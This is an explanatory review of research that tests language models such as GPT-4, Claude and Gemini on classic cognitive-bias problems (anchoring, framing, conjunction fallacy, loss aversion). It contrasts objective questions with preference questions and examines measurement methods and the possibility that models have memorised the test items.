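# Human-like cognitive biases in language models: questions with right answers and questions of preference

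## Objective questions, preference questions and how bias is measured

A cognitive bias is a systematic shift in judgement caused by something that should not matter, or a systematic departure from a stated standard of rationality. Psychologists and economists have documented such biases in people for about fifty years, mostly with short written problems. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, read and produce text, so researchers can give them the same problems almost word for word. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025) give two reasons for doing so in *Behavioral Economics of AI*. Banks and other firms are adopting models for financial advice and risk assessment, and social scientists have begun to use models in research on human behaviour, generally treating them as neutral tools.

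Whether an answer shows bias depends on the kind of question. Suppose a disease affects 1 person in 1,000, and a test for it comes out positive in 5% of the people who do not have it. What is the chance that someone who tests positive has the disease? Assume that the test never misses a case. Then, among 1,000 people, one has the disease and tests positive, and about 50 of the other 999 test positive too. Roughly one in 51 positive results is therefore correct, so the answer is about 2%. *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving* (Johnson and Tubau, 2015) reports that when researchers gave this problem to physicians, 18% answered correctly and 45% said 95%.

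Suppose someone offers a choice between $800 for certain and an 85% chance of $1,000, with nothing otherwise. The gamble is worth more on average, since 0.85 × $1,000 is $850. Yet a large majority of people take the $800, according to the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1984) in *Choices, Values, and Frames*. That choice is not a mistake for a person who owes $800 in rent on Friday, or for one who would hate to go home with nothing. Kahneman and Tversky presume that people are entitled to their own values.

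The disease problem is an objective question: it has an answer that someone can check. The choice between the sum and the gamble is a preference question, because the answer depends on what the chooser wants, such as how much risk to accept. Economists draw nearly the same line. Bini and colleagues divide rationality into rational beliefs and rational preferences, and their "belief-based" tasks are objective questions. The standard for beliefs is Bayes' law, which for the disease problem gives

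P(disease | positive) = (0.001 × 1) / (0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0.05) ≈ 0.02.

The standard for preferences is expected utility, which weights the value of each outcome by its probability and favors the option with the highest sum. "Value" here means value to the chooser, which need not rise in proportion to money. Someone to whom the second $1,000 matters less than the first will often turn down a gamble with a higher average payoff, which economists call risk aversion. That choice is rational by this standard.

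A preference question becomes an objective one when its aim is stated. If a model is told to maximise average winnings, the right answer to the $800 problem is the gamble. If the instructions don't state an aim, the model still chooses, and the trade-off its choice implies is its default preference. The wording of a test can obscure this distinction. In *A Manager and an AI Walk into a Bar*, Chen, Kirshner and colleagues asked models which of two lotteries "is better". Each lottery had two equally likely payouts, $5.50 or $4.50 in one and $9 or $1 in the other, so both paid $5 on average. The question doesn't define "better", although its wording suggests that there is a correct answer.

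Some questions fall between the two kinds because they ask for an estimate of a fact that the person or model does not know, such as the percentage of United Nations members that were African in some past year. These questions are objective, since a reference book would settle them, but one wrong guess is evidence only of ignorance. To find a bias, the researcher has to ask the question again with an irrelevant detail changed and see whether the guesses change.

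### The biases in people

Anchoring is the tendency of an estimate to shift towards a number seen beforehand. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes the classic demonstration. Participants watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number, said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 in the group that saw a 10 and 45 in the group that saw a 65. Payments for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

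Base-rate neglect means giving too little weight to how common something is. The physicians who answered 95% apparently ignored that only one person in a thousand has the disease. In another experiment from the same 1974 article, participants read short personality sketches and judged how likely each was to describe an engineer rather than a lawyer. One group read that the sketches came from a pool of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and the other read that the pool had 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. The two groups gave essentially the same probabilities.

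The conjunction fallacy is the judgement that two things are more likely together than one of them is alone. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described a woman named Linda as outspoken, a former philosophy student and concerned with social justice. They asked 142 students whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second cannot be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85% chose it. That answer breaks a rule of probability even though there is no single correct probability that Linda is a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman point out that people with different knowledge may properly assign different probabilities to the same event, and that outside random sampling, probability theory only requires a person's probabilities to be consistent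 with each other.

An order effect is a change in the answer when the same options or questions appear in a different order. Machine-learning researchers often call it position bias. Tversky and Kahneman gave high-school students five seconds to estimate a product. The median estimate was 2,250 among students who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 among those who saw the same numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. They classed this effect as a form of anchoring, on the result of the first few multiplications. Researchers usually test language models more simply, by swapping the first and second options. Tversky and Kahneman made that swap in the Linda problem, and it had no effect on their students.

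A framing effect occurs when people choose differently because the same outcomes are described differently. In the best-known case, a disease is expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and one with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving no one, and 72% preferred the certain option. A second group read the options in terms of deaths, and only 22% chose the certain option when it was worded as "400 people will die".

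Loss aversion is the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of equal size. Kahneman and Tversky mention one sample of undergraduates, most of whom refused to bet $10 on a coin toss unless they could win at least $30.

Ambiguity aversion is a dislike of bets whose odds are unknown. For example, an urn might hold 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion, and a correct bet pays $100. Many people prefer betting on red to betting on black, but also prefer "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". The first choice makes sense only if they expect fewer than 30 black balls, and the second only if they expect more than 30, so no single estimate justifies both. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, argued that many reasonable people do not wish to follow the standard axioms in such situations.

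Base-rate neglect and the conjunction fallacy involve objective questions, while loss aversion and ambiguity aversion involve preference questions. The other biases are harder to classify. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) tested for anchoring by mentioning the total of two dice and then asking for an appropriate sentence, between three and nine months, in a shoplifting case. That question has no objectively correct answer. Order effects can appear with any question that has a list of options.

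The human figures also depend on wording. In another study that Johnson and Tubau review, 72% of participants solved the disease problem when it used whole numbers of people instead of percentages and stated outright that the test detects every case. The comparison with the 18% of physicians is rough, since the participants differed as well as the text, but it suggests that human performance should not be treated as a fixed quantity.

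### One choice described twice

A single preference question has no right answer, but the answers to two such questions can be inconsistent. In 1979, Kahneman and Tversky published a pair of problems that show this with small sums of money.

In the first problem, you receive 1,000 on top of whatever you own, then choose between gaining 500 for certain and an even chance of gaining 1,000 or nothing. Most people take the certain 500. In the second problem, you receive 2,000, then choose between losing 500 for certain and an even chance of losing 1,000 or nothing. This time, most people choose the gamble.

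The two problems offer the same final amounts, described from different starting points. In the first, the safe option ends at 1,000 + 500 = 1,500, and the gamble ends at 1,000 or 2,000 with equal chances. In the second, the safe option ends at 2,000 − 500 = 1,500, and the gamble again ends at 1,000 or 2,000 with equal chances.

To see why switching breaks expected utility, write u(x) for the value to you of ending up x better off than you began. In both problems the safe option is worth u(1,500) and the gamble is worth ½u(1,000) + ½u(2,000). Preferring the safe option in the first problem means that

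u(1,500) > ½u(1,000) + ½u(2,000),

and preferring the gamble in the second means that the same inequality runs the other way. No function u, however cautious or reckless, satisfies both. Someone who is averse to risk should play safe twice, and someone who enjoys risk should gamble twice.

Every option in the pair has the same average, 1,500, so a chooser who cares only about the average is indifferent and could switch between the two problems without being inconsistent. But indifference does not explain why the majority choice among people changed with the words "winning" and "losing". If people broke the tie by tossing a coin, they would gamble equally often in both problems.

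Kahneman and Tversky explain the switch by proposing that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, not as final sums, and so ignore the initial 1,000 or 2,000. Each extra unit matters less as a gain grows, which favours the sure gain, and hurts less as a loss grows, which favours the gamble over the sure loss. In their view, the switch violates invariance, the principle that the order of someone's preferences should not depend on how the options are described. Invariance requires less than the whole of expected utility theory, which not everyone accepts as the right standard.

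### How a model becomes a test subject

A language model produces text in pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every step it assigns a token score (a "logit") to each possible next token, and the software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. With scores z and temperature T, the probability of token i is

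exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T).

If a model must answer "A" or "B" and its score for A is higher by 1, it answers A in about 73% of draws at temperature 1, about 88% at temperature 0.5, and every time at temperature zero. The difference in scores is the same in all three cases. A model choosing the safe option 88% of the time is therefore not directly comparable to 88% of a group of people choosing it.

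Researchers collect many answers by sending the same prompt repeatedly, each time as a new request with no memory of earlier ones. Bini and colleagues sent each question 100 times at temperature 0.5 and treated every call as one participant. Chen and colleagues made 30 calls in each experimental condition at temperature 1, using versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from June 2023. However, a hundred calls to one model are closer to asking one forgetful person a hundred times than to asking a hundred people. They give a very precise measure of that model's answer to that wording, but little information about how it would handle another problem of the same type. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, therefore counts each problem, rather than each call, as an independent observation, giving 30 observations from 12,350 calls.

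For the 1,000 and 2,000 pair, Bini and colleagues put both problems in a single prompt and told the model to treat each scenario as completely separate. They asked for a choice, a confidence level between 0 and 1, a short explanation, and a label for the reasoning as intuitive or analytical. Using a single prompt copies experiments in which the same person answers both problems, but it also gives the model both descriptions at once, which might make their equivalence easier to detect. Kahneman and Tversky report that framing effects persist in people even when they answer both versions within a few minutes.

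The other common design uses paired prompts. A control prompt describes a decision, and a treatment prompt describes the same decision with one feature added or changed, such as a number or a description in terms of losses. This feature has to be irrelevant to the decision. If a prompt mentions a colleague's estimate, moving towards it may be reasonable, because the colleague might know something useful. The wheel of fortune and the dice avoid this problem because their results are clearly not evidence.

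The Linda problem and the 600-person disease problem appear in countless textbooks and web pages, so a model may reproduce the textbook answer without being able to solve a new problem of the same form. Human experiments rarely face this difficulty on the same scale. Imperatrice and colleagues therefore ran edited versions of most tasks alongside the originals, and the two sometimes gave opposite results. Chen and colleagues moved each problem into business settings, but rewording a problem can change its right answer. Their factory version of the disease-test problem keeps the original structure, with 1 widget in 1,000 defective and a detector that has a false positive rate of 5%. Their version about returned smartphones instead gives 5% as the share of returned phones that are undamaged. On a plain reading, the chance that a returned phone is defective is then 95%, the answer that counts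 as base-rate neglect in the original.

After a model has learned to predict text from a very large collection of writing, developers usually train it further to give answers that human raters prefer. This step is known as training on human feedback, or RLHF. Developers also train some models, called reasoning models, to write out intermediate thinking before they answer. A researcher can request a cap on the length of that thinking, but models sometimes exceed it. Kraishan found that 79% of calls to one reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, went over a cap of 1,024 tokens.

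### Two ways of scoring

One way to score an answer is to compare it with a standard of rationality. Bini and colleagues sort each response into one of three groups. A rational response matches what an agent with rational beliefs and preferences would choose. A human-like response departs from that standard in the way most human participants do. They label all remaining responses "other".

The alternative ignores whether any single answer is good and measures the shift between paired prompts. Kraishan has models answer on a numbered scale, and computes

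s = k × (μ_T − μ_C) / (n − 1),

where μ_T and μ_C are the average options chosen under treatment and control, n is the number of options, and k is +1 or −1, set so that a positive score always means movement in the human direction. If the control average on an 11-point scale is 5, the treatment average is 7 and k is +1, the score is 2/10, or +0.2. A negative score is a reversed bias, a systematic shift opposite to the human one. "Bias" in this sense means sensitivity to the irrelevant feature. A model that answers 95% to the disease problem however anyone phrases it would score a perfect zero.

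The two methods can disagree even about the 1,000 and 2,000 pair, which has only four possible patterns of choice.

| First problem (gains) | Second problem (losses) | Strict preferences fit expected utility? | Category used by Bini and colleagues | Shift between descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | Yes | Rational | None |
| Safe | Gamble | No | Human-like | Human direction |
| Gamble | Gamble | Yes | Other | None |
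| Gamble | Safe | No | Other | Reversed |

In the third row, a chooser who likes risk and gambles both times is consistent and shows no framing effect, but falls outside the "rational" group because Bini and colleagues treat the risk-averse answer as the rational one. Their standard for this question therefore requires a particular attitude to risk as well as consistency. The "other" group combines this consistent gambler with any model whose choices reverse the human pattern, so readers can't identify a reversed bias without a breakdown of that group.

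Signed shift scores cancel out when averaged if a model moves strongly with the human pattern on one problem and strongly against it on the next, so Kraishan also reports the size of each shift without its sign. That size cannot be negative, and with ten random answers per prompt, some of it will be due to chance. It is therefore safer for comparing two models tested in the same way than for deciding whether one model is biased at all.

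Both methods depend on what the researcher records as the answer. Jev is a model that returns a probability for every option along with its choice. When Imperatrice and colleagues reframed gains as losses, the share of cases in which Jev chose the certain option fell only from 100% to 97%, but the average probability it gave to the gamble rose by 34 percentage points. A count of choices would show almost no framing effect, but software that uses the probabilities would be affected by a large one. Imperatrice and colleagues decline to combine their tasks into a single bias score because the tasks differ in their standards and in the form of the answer. It is hard to see what unit could measure both a few extra days on a shoplifter's sentence and a broken rule of probability.

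## The view that models are accurate on facts and human-like on preferences

Chen et al. and Bini et al. independently reached nearly the same conclusion. In their experiments, the more capable models usually answered objective questions correctly. On preference questions, the same models tended to choose as most people do, and did so more than weaker models, even where the human choice violates expected utility theory. If this is right, users can infer little from a model's accuracy on checkable questions about how it will choose when the answer depends on what someone wants.

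Developers have since replaced all the models in both studies several times. Chen and colleagues first posted their paper in March 2023, and their main results come from June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Bini and colleagues collected their data in 2024, and their newest models, including Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, date from that year.

### Eighteen biases in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

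Chen and colleagues chose 18 biases that matter to managers of stock, suppliers and production. They gave the models each test in its original wording, in a version about inventory or purchasing, and in a version about another part of a business. They report that the models mirrored the human bias in almost half of the experiments and departed from it in the rest.

GPT-4 did best on problems that a formula can solve. On the disease-test problem, it gave the answer scored as correct, about 2%, in every call across all three versions. GPT-3.5 made some mistakes but still did far better than the physicians.

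In another test, people and models estimate how many different patterns of stops a bus can make if it stops at exactly r of the ten stations on its route. The answer is 10! / (r! × (10 − r)!), which gives 45 for two stops, 252 for five and 45 again for eight, since choosing eight stations to stop at is the same as choosing two to skip. People's median estimates fall steadily as the number of stops rises, apparently because patterns with few stops are easier to picture. The models' median answer was right in every condition, and GPT-4's odds of an error were about an eighth of GPT-3.5's. On three short trick puzzles, such as finding the price of a ball when a bat and ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more, people average 1.24 correct answers. GPT-3.5 averaged 2.7, and GPT-4 got all three right every time.

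In the lottery test, one of the preference questions, both options first paid $5 on average. Chen and colleagues then raised the riskier lottery's top prize from $9 to $9.50, which brought its average to $5.25. GPT-3.5 tended to choose the risky lottery, and GPT-4 the safe one. GPT-4's share of risky choices was 84% lower than GPT-3.5's in the first pair and 93% lower in the second. This caution is human-like, but it isn't an error, because expected utility theory allows someone to give up 25 cents on average to avoid a wide spread of outcomes.

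The endowment effect, the tendency to value something more because one owns it, is harder to defend. In one scenario, a $2 ticket gives a 2.08% chance of winning $70, so it is worth about $1.46 on average. GPT-4 almost always advised against buying the ticket, but when the user already owned it and a friend offered $2, GPT-4 always advised keeping it. GPT-3.5 showed no such gap with the original wording.

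In Ellsberg's urn problem, GPT-3.5 often overlooked that the black and yellow balls add up to a fixed number, and its answers made little sense. GPT-4 followed the description and then preferred the known odds in both bets, as many people do. Chen and colleagues remark that the bias became more severe in the more capable model once it could follow the question.

The largest effect came from a test of anticipated regret. A student on the way to a quiz suspects that the car is unlocked, and the prompt asks the reader to imagine either a burglary or arriving late to the quiz. Among human participants, 69% chose to check the car after imagining the burglary and 35% after imagining the late arrival. GPT-4 went straight to class in 3% of calls with the burglary prompt and 100% with the late-arrival prompt. GPT-3.5 went back to the car almost every time with either prompt.

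Anton Ovchinnikov, one of the paper's co-authors, said in INFORMS's press release *AI Thinks Like Us* (2025), "When a decision has a clear right answer, AI nails it." He added that models may fall into the same traps as people when a decision requires judgement.

### Results from the same study that do not fit

GPT-4 did badly on several objective questions. When Chen and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for 50 random coin tosses, both switched between heads and tails too often. People do this too, and psychologists connect the habit with the gambler's fallacy. The usual measure is the correlation between each toss and the next, which is about zero for a fair coin. It was −0.11 for GPT-3.5 and −0.34 for GPT-4, so the stronger model was further from random. If heads and tails are equally common, a correlation of c means that the sequence switches (1 − c)/2 of the time, or about 55% for GPT-3.5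 and 67% for GPT-4.

GPT-4 also failed the Linda problem, which was presented as a task of ranking eight statements. In all three versions, it committed the conjunction fallacy significantly more often than the researchers estimated random ranking would. The result was similar on a logic puzzle about four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides show E, K, 4 and 7, and the rule is that a vowel always comes with an even number. Testing the rule requires turning over E and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break it. Most people choose E alone, or E and 4. GPT-4 mostly gave one of those two wrong answers and did worse than GPT-3.5.

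In *Managers versus ChatGPT*, Kirshner, another of the co-authors, offers a more careful version of the split that allows for these failures. The models apply a formula if they can identify one, he says, fall back on human-like shortcuts when an objective question has no obvious formula, and favour low-risk options when the question is subjective. On this account, an objective question is safe only if it also looks like a calculation.

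GPT-4 also differed from people on several preference questions. Offered $3,000 for certain or an 80% chance of $4,000, 80% of people take the certain gain, but only 8% accept a certain loss of $3,000 over an 80% chance of losing $4,000. GPT-4 took the certain option both times. It also preferred the certain programme in the 600-person disease problem under both descriptions, so the framing did not change its cautious choice. People tend to keep funding a failing project because they have already spent money on it, and to demand a higher yearly return for a short wait than for a long one, but GPT-4 did neither. In one question, stating discounts as percentages shifted GPT-4's answers in the opposite direction to people's.

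The table sorts GPT-4's answers to the original wordings by kind of question, and includes two further tests. In one, GPT-4 overestimated how often its answers were right. In the other, about Russian roulette, it gave a higher value to removing the only bullet than to removing one of four, although both lower the probability of being shot by the same amount, 1/6.

| Kind of question | GPT-4 showed the human bias | GPT-4 did not |
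|---|---|---|
| Objective | Coin tosses; Linda; four cards; confidence in its own answers | Disease test; bus stops; trick puzzles |
| Preference | Safe and risky lotteries; lottery ticket; Ellsberg's urn; anticipated regret; Russian roulette | Certain and risky losses; 600-person disease; failing project; waiting for money; discounts |

That is four of seven objective tests and five of ten preference tests, so the proportions are similar. The count depends on which tests were included and doesn't measure the size of each effect. People often draw a broader conclusion from the study than it supports. It does show that GPT-4 was very accurate on problems with a known formula and more human-like than GPT-3.5 on some preference questions.

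### Sixteen questions and twelve models

Bini and colleagues provide better evidence for the split, because they sorted their questions into the two kinds in advance and tested more models. They tested a large recent model, a smaller recent one and an older one from each of four families: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama.

The first two of the six preference questions are the 1,000 and 2,000 pair and a version of Ellsberg's urn. The third offers an even chance of winning $110 or losing $100. The fourth is a choice between a 1 in 1,000 chance of $5,000 and a certain $5, first as a gain and then as a loss. The fifth asks whether to drive five minutes to save $5 on a $15 calculator, and then on a $125 one. The sixth is a choice between $100 today and $110 tomorrow, and then between $100 in 30 days and $110 in 31. The ten objective questions cover sample size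 (three questions), the engineers and lawyers, Linda with only two statements, the chance of tails after a head, the four cards, the African members of the United Nations, and two forms of overconfidence.

In the table below, a question counts as rational or human-like if a statistically clear majority of its 100 responses were of that type.

| Main model | Preference: human-like | Preference: rational | Preference: neither | Objective: rational | Objective: human-like | Objective: neither |
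|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 | 0 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| All four | 15 of 24 | 5 of 24 | 4 of 24 | 31 of 40 | 6 of 40 | 3 of 40 |

Together, the four models were human-like on 63% of the preference questions and 15% of the objective ones. The difference is real but varies by model. Gemini 1.5 Pro fits the view almost perfectly, but GPT-4 was as often rational as human-like on preferences, and Llama 3 70B was as often human-like as rational on objective questions. In a well-known human pattern, people tend to prefer a long shot at $5,000 to a certain $5, but would rather lose $5 than run a small risk of losing $5,000. None of the four models gave that pair of answers in any of its 100 responses.

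Differences between models fit this view. On preference questions, the share of rational responses was 23 percentage points lower for large recent models than for older ones, and the share of human-like responses was 27 points higher. On objective questions, the rational share was 41 points higher and the human-like share 33 points lower. Bini and colleagues also compared large recent models with smaller recent ones. The large models' rational share was 33 points lower on preference questions and 24 points higher on objective questions. Their human-like share on preference questions was 22 points higher, but this difference was not statistically significant. The researchers conjecture that training on human feedback partly explains the trend in preferences.

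These changes were large in some model families. Gemini 1.0 Pro, the oldest Gemini in the study, gave mostly correct answers to two of the ten objective questions. The smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash did so for five, and Gemini 1.5 Pro for all ten. On preferences, Claude 2 gave mostly human-like answers to one of the six questions, the small Claude 3 Haiku to three, and Claude 3 Opus to four.

The two studies' results for GPT-4 differ in several places. In Bini and colleagues' data, it solved the four-card puzzle in all 100 responses, although it had failed the identically worded puzzle in Chen and colleagues' experiment. It also showed the human switch between gains and losses every time on the 1,000 and 2,000 pair, after showing no such switch in the earlier tests. This may be partly because the two groups used different versions. The later GPT-4 could read 128,000 tokens at once, a capacity OpenAI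 added after June 2023.

Other disagreements come from differences in the tasks. In the Linda problem, the logical relation between the statements is easy to see when there are only two, and hard to see in a list of eight. Asked for the probability of tails after a head, all four main models answered one half. GPT-4 could very likely have given the same answer in 2023 while producing sequences of coin flips that contradicted it. A model can state a rule of probability correctly and still fail to follow it in another task, so the name of a bias is a poor guide to what a test measured.

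### Forecasts and stock charts

Bini and colleagues also ran two longer experiments that were closer to real financial work. Only six of the twelve models could read images, so these experiments excluded the Llama models and the older ones.

The first experiment was an objective task, forecasting a random series. Each value depends on the one before it:

x_t = μ + ρ x_(t−1) + ε_t.

Here μ is a constant, set to zero, and ε_t is a random shock with a standard deviation of 20. The persistence ρ is the fraction of each value that carries over to the next. If ρ is 0.4 and the current value is 50, the best forecast of the next value is 0.4 × 50 = 20. The best forecast for five steps ahead is 0.4⁵ × 50, or about 0.5.

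Bini and colleagues showed the models a chart of 40 past values and asked them to forecast the next two. They then revealed one more value and asked for new forecasts, for five rounds in all. They used 600 simulated series, with persistence (ρ) set to one of six values between 0 and 1, and inferred the persistence implied by each model's forecasts. For forecasts one step ahead, the implied persistence was close to the true value for GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro. It was too high for their smaller counterparts, especially when true persistence was low, an error people also make.

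The large models also made the human error when forecasting five steps ahead. This weakens the claim that they are accurate on objective questions, since the one-step and five-step forecasts rest on the same rule. However, the measure exaggerates small mistakes at long range, because it recovers the persistence by taking the fifth root of the ratio of the forecast to the current value. Suppose the true ρ is zero, so that the best forecast is always zero, and a model forecasts 1 when the current value is 50. The ratio is 0.02, and its fifth root is about 0.46. An error of one unit would therefore count as a large bias, even though random shocks typically move the series by 20. The direction of the result is informative, but the size of the gap on this scale overstates its practical importance.

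The large models made worse one-step forecasts when they were told the equation behind the series, while human forecasters given the same information were unaffected. A model that worked from the formula should have made better forecasts.

The second experiment concerned preferences. Each model saw price charts for 1,000 American stocks and decided how much of 1,000 units to invest in each, with the rest going into a safe bank account. Earlier research found that people invest more when the eye-catching parts of a chart show high returns. Bini and colleagues measured this "visual salience" for each chart and report that the large models' decisions depended on it more than the small models' did, as the split would predict.

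The stock charts add little support for the claim that models are human-like on preferences. In the regression, investment by the small GPT and Gemini models fell as visual salience rose, with coefficients of −0.0105 and −0.0301. Adding the estimated effect of size gives about −0.002 for the large GPT model and −0.008 for the large Gemini model, so these two opposed the human pattern less than the small models did, but they still did not follow it. Only Claude 3 Opus, at about +0.017, invested more as salience rose, as people do.

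### Six questions and uncertain model sizes

There are only six preference questions, so a single one changes a model's score by 17 percentage points. Three of the six test parts of the same theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of gains and losses. Sending each question 100 times does not make up for having so few questions. Bini and colleagues partly allow for this by grouping responses to the same question when they calculate margins of error. But margins calculated from six or ten groups tend to be too narrow, and several of the effects on preferences were only just significant.

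The conclusions about size are weaker still. Bini and colleagues label GPT-4o the small version of GPT-4 but list no parameter count for it. GPT-4o came out a year after GPT-4 and scored higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (88.7 against 86.5). In the Gemini pair, the large model leads on MMLU by less than one point, and the parameter counts for both models are unofficial estimates. Only the Llama pair has public sizes for both models. The effect that the study attributes to scale may be a mixture of size, age and differences in training.

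### Whether the models recall the questions

Nearly all of these tests are as famous as the Linda problem, so their solutions were probably in the models' training data. For the preference questions, textbooks usually report what most people choose. A model that only reproduced this material would answer the objective questions correctly and the preference questions as people do. It would show the split that the two studies describe even if it had no general ability or tendency to answer that way.

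Textbooks also explain that the human choice violates expected utility theory. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, tested whether models take such explanations into account. They gave GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 the abstract of one of three research papers on loss aversion, then asked whether to accept various coin-toss bets. People weighed losses 1.96 times as heavily as gains in the first paper, 1.31 times in the second, and 1.07 times in the third. The models showed more loss aversion when the paper reported more, even though the text presented it as a bias. Similarly, when Bini and colleagues added a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings as a warning, rational answers became rarer.

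This makes imitation plausible but doesn't prove it. Yechiam and Tarabeih instructed the models to answer using only the information provided, which partly explains why they copied the paper. A text in the prompt may also influence a model much more than one of the many texts it was trained on.

For questions with right answers, the clearest evidence of recall comes from Jev, a newer system. Imperatrice and colleagues gave Jev the Linda-type problem in its original form, and it answered correctly in all 500 responses. When they changed the person, occupation and activist group, it was wrong in all 500, with an average confidence of about 95%. Across 30 variants, it broke the conjunction rule 54% of the time. Jev is a specialised model that writes no text, so a general chatbot might do better. The same study also contains evidence against recall, since Jev solved three rewritten trick puzzles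 every time.

Anchoring results are also hard to interpret when a model knows the answer. The classic experiment works because people do not know how many African countries belong to the United Nations. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro resisted the anchor in this experiment in 2024, but they may simply have known the number. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) reports that three newer models gave the correct number, 54, in 93% to almost 100% of cases, and that the anchors had a negligible effect. Such results are weak evidence that a model would resist an anchor when making a forecast or valuation that nobody can look up.

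Chen and colleagues' rewritten versions partly answer the objection. In one of the original trick puzzles, lily pads double in area every day and cover a lake in 48 days. The puzzle asks when they covered half the lake, and the answer is 47 days. In the inventory version, stock doubles every week and fills a store in 48 weeks, but the question is when the store was a quarter full, so the answer is 46 weeks. A model repeating the textbook answer would have said 47. GPT-4 answered correctly in a clear majority of calls, but GPT-3.5 did not.

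The returned-phone problem suggests the opposite. GPT-4 answered 2% every time, and the researchers scored that as correct, although a plain reading of the problem gives 95%. A reader might reasonably guess that the question was meant to be the standard problem. Still, GPT-4's answer looks more like recognition of a familiar template than a calculation from the stated facts.

GPT-4's human-like preferences held up less well than its right answers when the setting changed. In the inventory versions, its dislike of unknown odds became a preference for them (the story was about an importer choosing which fruit to order). The effect of anticipated regret disappeared. In the business versions of Russian roulette, GPT-4 put more value on reducing the larger risk, whereas people, and GPT-4 in its earlier answers, favoured eliminating the smaller one. The endowment effect, however, persisted in all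 three settings. The consistency across contexts that Chen and colleagues describe as notable is mostly on the objective questions, where GPT-4 reliably got some right and others wrong. Its answers to the preference questions are harder to interpret as a stable attitude to risk or regret.

### Newer models and written reasoning

Neither study included a reasoning model. Bini and colleagues' template also put the choice before the explanation. Because a language model writes from beginning to end, it had to give its answer before it could write out any working. Its correct answers under that restriction are either impressive or a further sign of recall. The human-like choices might have changed if the model had first written down the final sums in the 1,000 and 2,000 pair, which are equal.

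Work from 2026 covers newer models, but none of it repeats the original comparison exactly. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) asked models to answer as "digital twins", each imitating a particular person from a human sample, and checked whether 16 effects found in that sample reappeared. Gemma-4-31B reproduced 5 of them, DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced 11, and four other models reproduced 6 or 7. One would expect models told to imitate people to show more human bias than in their ordinary answers, but most of them still missed more than half of the effects. The newer models were not uniformly more human-like, although DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced more effects than two earlier DeepSeek models, which reproduced 7 each.

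Research on framing challenges this view more directly. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 comparison of 20 models on risky choices. In the configurations tested, the conversational models' choices depended on whether the options were described as gains or losses, and the reasoning models' choices did not. The conversational models also chose differently depending on whether they read the odds or saw a record of past outcomes. If that result extends to other preference questions, the description "human-like on preferences" applies mainly to models that answer without working through the problem first. A reasoning model could still be as cautious as most people, but its caution would not depend on whether the prompt described gains or losses.

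## The view that bias also reaches questions with a right answer

Kirshner concedes that models may err on objective questions that have no obvious formula. Such questions are common. For example, events will settle the size of next year's wheat harvest and the final cost of a bridge repair, but nobody can calculate either today. On the view that bias reaches such questions too, a model that has to estimate an answer rather than compute it is open to many of the errors that people make, even though a right answer exists.

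Most of the evidence concerns anchoring. Researchers have also found conjunction errors in recent models, and a tendency to look for evidence that supports a guess the model has already made.

### Measuring the pull of an anchor

Psychologists express the strength of anchoring as an index. They show a high anchor to one group and a low anchor to another, then compute

anchoring index = (median estimate after high anchor − median estimate after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor).

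Suppose the true value is 100, the anchors are 150 and 67, and the median estimates are 110 and 95. The index is (110 − 95)/(150 − 67), or about 0.18. An index of 0 means that the anchors made no difference, and an index of 1 means that the estimates moved as far apart as the anchors. In the wheel-of-fortune experiment, anchors of 10 and 65 produced median estimates of 25 and 45, which gives an index of 20/55, or about 0.36. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025) puts the usual human range at 0.4 to 0.6.

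The index can be read as a weight. If someone mixes a private guess g with an anchor a, and gives the anchor a weight of w, the estimate is

w × a + (1 − w) × g.

Subtracting the low estimate from the high one cancels the private guess and leaves w × (high anchor − low anchor). Dividing by the difference between the anchors then gives w. In the example, the anchor has a weight of 0.18 and the private guess is about 101.

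The weight an anchor should get depends on where it came from. A number from a roulette wheel is an irrelevant anchor and should get no weight, but someone unsure of the answer could reasonably give a weight of 0.5 or more to an informative anchor, such as a number from a reliable reference book. Many tests fall between these cases because the model must judge whether a quantity is higher or lower than a number whose source is not given. People seldom pick such numbers at random in ordinary conversation, so there is some reason for a model to treat the number as a hint.

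The index does not measure accuracy. Estimates of 210 and 195 would also give 0.18, although both are about twice the true value.

### Whether stronger models anchor less

Huang and colleagues tested eleven models on 100 questions, most of which they generated with DeepSeek-R1 and then checked by hand. Sixty questions followed the classic two steps. For example, the model first said whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords, and then estimated the number. The other forty began with an irrelevant number, such as a slot machine result of 114 before a question about the weight of a pelican.

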